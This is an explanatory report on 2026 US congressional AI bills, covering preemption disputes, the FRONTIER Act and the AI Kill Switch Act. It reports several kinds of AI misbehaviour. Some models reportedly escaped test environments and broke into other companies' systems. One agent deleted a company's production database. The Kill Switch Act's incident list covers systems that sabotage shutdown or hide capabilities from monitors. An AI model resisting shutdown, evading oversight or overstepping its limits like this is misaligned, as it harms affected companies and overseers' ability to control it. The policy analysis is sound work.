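Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stronger AI safeguards, criticized the distinction between development and use. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argued that only developers control a model's training data and weights, so only they can make the deeper changes that many state laws demand. For example, ensuring that a chatbot never encourages suicide may require different training, so a company facing Connecticut's law could claim that the state was really regulating development.

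Courts would probably reject that claim in most cases, because the draft covered only laws "specifically" regulating development. ARI also understates what companies can do after training, since they can check users' ages and filter what a chatbot writes.

The group's argument about evidence is stronger. If a hiring system turns down older applicants, the proof of discrimination may be in the developer's records of how it trained and tested the model. General civil rights law would still apply, and a court could order the developer to hand over those records, but a state could no longer pass an AI law requiring the developer to keep them.

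ARI's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. The group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the sponsors for working across parties and addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

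The draft would have left most of those child safety and consumer laws in place, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Bullock made the same complaint more precisely. He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so broad.

The sponsors replied that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules, so a passive administration could not ignore them. They added that preemption would end after three years, forcing Congress to revisit the subject. Trahan also answered her critics on the radio the day after the release, in WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026). Both sponsors had invited changes from the start, and they made some large changes seven weeks later.

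### What the FRONTIER Act kept and changed

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with the same four colleagues. They kept the draft's safety plans, audits, incident reports and daily fines, but dropped its long sections on the workforce and research. The table compares the two texts using the sponsors' summaries, including the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

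| | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
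| Companies needing continuous outside assessment | The same | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Government office in charge | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Emergency power over a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict it |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision |

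California could probably keep AB 2013 under the narrower preemption, though not under the broader one, because the law requires a summary of training data, not a report on catastrophic risk. The narrower clause would still override the three state laws on frontier models, which Trahan's office named as its targets.

The draft would have let a company raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model while avoiding the main duties, as long as its revenue was below $500 million. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by lowering the threshold to $50 million, though a company with almost no revenue would still avoid those duties. However, the Act's new spending test reduces coverage by exempting companies that have spent less than $1 billion on AI development.

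The sponsors tightened the definition of catastrophic risk. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft had left out the state laws' requirement that the harm come from a "single incident". Without it, a developer might have to add up harm from many unconnected events, such as a long run of small frauds. The FRONTIER Act restored the requirement and limited the definition to models that help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape their developer's or user's control.

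The emergency power was the biggest addition. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can stop the company from developing it, releasing it or using it internally. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal requires a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. No other federal official may restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

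This was a considerable step for Obernolte, who in 2024 had associated broad licensing of AI with Europe. The FRONTIER Act still lets companies release models without asking permission, but it also lets the government halt a model's development, a power well beyond anything the task force recommended.

ARI welcomed the changes but kept several objections. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson warned that preemption would take effect immediately, while the new market for auditors would take years to build. The sponsors had set a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules, but training and licensing competent auditors takes longer than writing rules. Congress could fix this fairly easily by letting state laws stand until the federal system is working.

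Carson also objected that the ban on state laws no longer had an end date, and that courts might extend it to laws on patient and consumer safety. The bill protects general laws and rules on how AI is used, which partly addresses his worry about the courts. The missing end date is harder to defend, since the sponsors had argued in June that an expiry date would keep Congress engaged.

Carson's remaining objection concerned who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, and Carson thought companies had too strong an incentive to release risky models. An outside assessor would review the largest companies' safeguards and would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which may be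 too long if the model is already public.

The sponsors defended the bill mainly as a compromise. In a release collected by Capitol Releases, Trahan's office stressed that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the process had worked. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but thought it could pass.

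### Trahan's revision and Obernolte's next role

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and Obernolte sat on both. The bill was still in committee when Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Trahan released a summary of her updated version on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported, with the full text to follow.

The new version drops the federal ceiling and would leave stronger state laws in force, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. The federal rules would instead be a floor, which Lieu prefers. Trahan would also place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require reports of near misses. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model if a developer failed to adequately address catastrophic risk. She wrote that the summer's bill had once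 seemed the most a Republican Congress would accept, and that its requirements were now "table stakes".

It is unclear whether Obernolte supports the revision. Trahan credited him with the July bill but described the revision as her own work. To support it, he would have to give up the uniform national standard he had sought in one form or another since May 2025, though he could accept the stronger oversight and still argue for preemption.

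Obernolte will have less power to insist on it. His colleagues elected him policy chair only for the rest of the current Congress, according to Capitol Releases, and that Congress ends in early January 2027. He also chairs the House Science Committee's subcommittee on research and technology, according to AIP's *Jay Obernolte*, but the new Democratic majority will choose its own chairs. It is not yet known what post he might hold in the next Congress. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 9925 before the session ends, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

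## Lieu's case for federal minimum standards and a shutdown power

Lieu wants federal AI rules to set minimum standards that states can strengthen. He also wants the government to be able to shut down a model that escapes human control. He agrees with Obernolte that fifty sets of state rules are inefficient, but he thinks AI is changing too quickly for Congress to stop the states from going further.

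### How his account of the danger changed

Lieu's early worries were mostly about the ways people were already using AI. His examples in the New York Times article *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023) included police facial recognition, which was less accurate for people with darker skin. Another was a Tesla whose self-driving feature had apparently stopped it suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel, causing a crash that injured nine people. He had ChatGPT write the article's first paragraph.

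Lieu wanted a new federal agency to regulate AI. He had spent more than two years on a bill about police use of facial recognition alone, and concluded that Congress could never write a separate law for every use of AI. He thought an agency would have experts, move faster than Congress and be able to reverse its own mistakes. He expected Congress to refuse to create one from nothing, so he proposed a commission to work out how to structure the agency and which kinds of AI it should regulate.

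Lieu introduced the National AI Commission Act in June 2023 with Eshoo and a Republican, Ken Buck. Earlier that year, he had introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT that urged Congress to focus on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2024). He and Senator Ed Markey also proposed a law to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress passed none of these. The task force later did much of the work he had planned for the commission, but it recommended sectoral regulation instead of a new agency. Lieu endorsed its report.

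By 2026 Lieu was more worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argued that an agent can be dangerous without malice, because it may pursue a task past limits that any person would respect. He gave the example of sending his son to buy milk with $4 when the price has gone up to $5. His son would come home without milk rather than rob a bank to get the money. Lieu thinks agents lack this common sense, and he mentioned one that had deleted a software company's entire production database in April. When he tried an agent, he gave it a new email account because he could not predict what it would do with his real one.

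Lieu therefore argues for a shutdown power. Companies test models in sealed environments, but some models have got out, and smarter ones will be harder to contain. Someone may also deliberately give a capable model a harmful goal. People need a way to stop a model when other safeguards fail, just as factories and subways have emergency stops and the government can order unsafe food, toys and cars off the market.

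This is a good reason to have a shutdown power, but the comparison with recalls also shows the power's limits. Carmakers and toymakers have to meet safety standards before they sell anything, but Lieu's shutdown bill sets no such standards for AI. He plans to deal with that stage separately, and at the end of November he was drafting "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" with a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It is not yet known which models that bill would cover, who would audit them or what would happen to a model that failed.

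Lieu has also tried a more modest approach, sponsoring a bill in May 2026 against nonconsensual deepfakes that would make it easier for whistleblowers to report concerns about AI. The bill drew on the task force's recommendations, and Lieu told CNBC that it was "not designed to be controversial", in an article his office republished as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

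### Which state laws he would let Congress override

Lieu does not object to preemption itself, but in December 2025 he said that Congress should set a "reasonable standard" before overriding state AI laws, which "can't simply be replaced with nothing" (Broadband Breakfast, *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*, 2025). More than 17 states were then advancing laws on child safety, synthetic media or transparency. He called the patchwork of state laws "not ideal" but thought states were justified in acting while Congress did not.

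The 2025 moratorium failed Lieu's test because it offered no federal standard. After the Senate removed it, he said "we should look to Congress" for regulation, according to the Insights Association's *Setting Regulatory Guardrails for AI* (2025). In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (2025), he objected to Trump's December executive order on constitutional grounds, calling it an attempted "end run" around the two failed bans. He said only Congress could create a national framework that preempts state laws. In March 2026, he and four other House Democrats introduced a bill to counter a new Republican push for a moratorium, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

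The Great American AI Act draft was a harder case, because Obernolte and Trahan did offer federal rules in return for preemption. Lieu discussed it in a July 2026 interview with The Hill, which his office republished as *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). He praised the two sponsors for taking on a difficult subject, but said that a ceiling would need "a very strong federal standard" and would have to allow for how fast AI was developing. He thought a ceiling was "a little dangerous" because nobody knew what AI would look like in two or three years. In November he was firmer, telling Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

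His two conditions are compatible if federal law overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress required companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, that law would override a state law allowing 30 days, but a state that required reports within three days could keep its rule.

Republicans object that such a floor would leave differing state laws in place. Issa told a hearing in September 2025 that the country could not produce the next generation of AI "with a patchwork of conflicting state laws", according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025). Lieu replied to the industry in November 2026 by asking whether companies wanted the federal government to regulate them or "50 states to do it". That makes his offer sound better than it is, since companies could face both federal and state rules under a floor.

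His point about speed is more persuasive. Congress is slow to react to new technology, as he complained in 2023, and if it set a ceiling too low, no state could make up for the mistake. A strong federal floor would also give states less reason to write their own rules. But it would not resolve Obernolte's concern about training, because one strict state could still in effect decide how companies train models nationwide.

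### The split among House Democrats

Lieu and Trahan disagreed publicly on 4 June 2026, the day her draft with Obernolte came out. Lieu and the other co-chairs of the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy wrote in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the draft's preemption clause, as did the ACLU and ARI.

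Trahan, joined by House Democrats Peters and Subramanyam, was in more of a hurry. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that she told reporters on 9 June she had taken on the work because she thought Congress had to act by the end of the year. Lieu said the same day that he shared her sense of urgency but that a bill needed consensus, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). He added that the commission's statement represented only the commission's views, not those of the party's leaders or the whole caucus. He also called the members' engagement "terrific" but said the draft left out many issues, as 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* reported.

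Timing also mattered. Lieu promised that the commission would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". A bill passed in the summer would have needed Republican votes and probably some preemption, but if Democrats waited, they might be able to write their own. They won the House in November. Trahan then published a summary of a planned revision with the kind of federal floor that Lieu wants, though she had not released the bill text by the end of the month. The drawback of waiting was that Congress had still passed no law on frontier models by early December.

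Lieu blamed Republicans for the inaction. In July he said he could not name one law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term. He overlooked the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate deepfakes.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

On 23 July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a conservative Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

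The bill covers a company only if it offers a powerful AI system to others and meets two financial tests. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, whatever the company paid for it. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a model took $150 million of computing to train and earned its developer $300 million last year. The model meets the cost test, but its revenue is too low for the bill to cover the developer. If the model earns $500 million this year, the bill will cover the developer next year. The bill could also exclude a much richer company that made its money elsewhere, because only revenue from the AI technology counts. The agency could close such gaps when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of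 the bill becoming law and every year after that.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or going back to an earlier version.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

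- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
- The system escapes control, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

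Only the second kind requires anyone to suffer harm. The fourth is so broad that it might cover an agent deleting a customer's database while trying to fix something else. Such a low threshold could give the government early warning, or it could overwhelm the agency with reports of minor failures. The deadline is too slow for an emergency, and Lieu's bill, unlike Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, has no faster one for urgent cases.

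Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department verifies the company's compliance.

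A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It could owe up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill has no clause overriding state AI laws, but it does override state public-records laws that would force the release of confidential information companies have given the department.

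### Whether it would reach the cases Lieu cites

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The bill "addresses the problems" behind this incident, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). As written, the bill probably would not have covered the incident, because a covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the breach began in an internal evaluation with an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the models entered another company's systems, but the bill's text does not settle the point.

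Lieu also cites break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, and those happened during testing too. The testing exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory and harms nobody, but it should not protect a company whose test affects the outside world. The bill may have been written without these cases in mind, because the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

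The other case in Lieu's announcement is also a poor match for the bill. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

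Lieu disagrees with people who conclude that the government already has the tools it needs. He says officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He is right that the law was clumsy. But a weakness in a model's safeguards is not one of the four kinds of incident in his bill, so his emergency power might not have applied in this case. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is broader because it does not require an incident and covers unreleased models.

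### Other objections and his replies

Lieu denies that the bill would hold back innovation. He compared it to crash testing for cars in a CNBC interview that his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Companies could build models as they liked, he said, so long as someone could shut down a model that turned out to be dangerous. But a shutdown could also hurt customers, since a hospital or power company that depended on a model could suddenly lose access to it. The bill addresses this only by directing the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules.

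The bill also does little about open models, since a developer cannot shut down the copies that other people run. Lieu called this "a difficult problem" and said the bill as written would not affect such models, though he might later include them in its alert system. This is a large gap if open models keep getting closer to the best closed ones.

Some conservatives object to the power itself. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Lieu replies that officials would restrict a model first and shut it down only when nothing less would work. His text requires an order to be proportionate, but it does not require the secretary to try a milder measure first, and orders have no expiry date, unlike those under the FRONTIER Act. Still, "on a whim" is an overstatement, since the secretary has to find that an incident has occurred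 and a company can challenge the order in court.

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. Lieu's bill specifies who decides, but it is vaguer about when a shutdown is justified, because many kinds of unintended behavior could count as a loss of control.

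Lieu often cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. People can support that requirement without agreeing on when an official should use the capability. Safety groups also back the bill, though Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

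### Caucus chair and the push before January

House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus by acclamation on 18 November 2026. The post is the party's fourth-highest in the House, and when he takes over in January he will be the first Asian American to hold it. He will help set the new majority's agenda, which gives him a better chance of getting a vote on his testing bill.

He does not want to wait that long for the AI Kill Switch Act. On 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. At the end of the month the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Republicans control the House until January. Its main advantages may be that it has a Republican co-sponsor and avoids the fight over state AI laws.

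That fight continued in early December. Lieu was due to speak at the National Press Club on 1 December, just before a panel on preemption. A Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate offered competing views on the panel, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).
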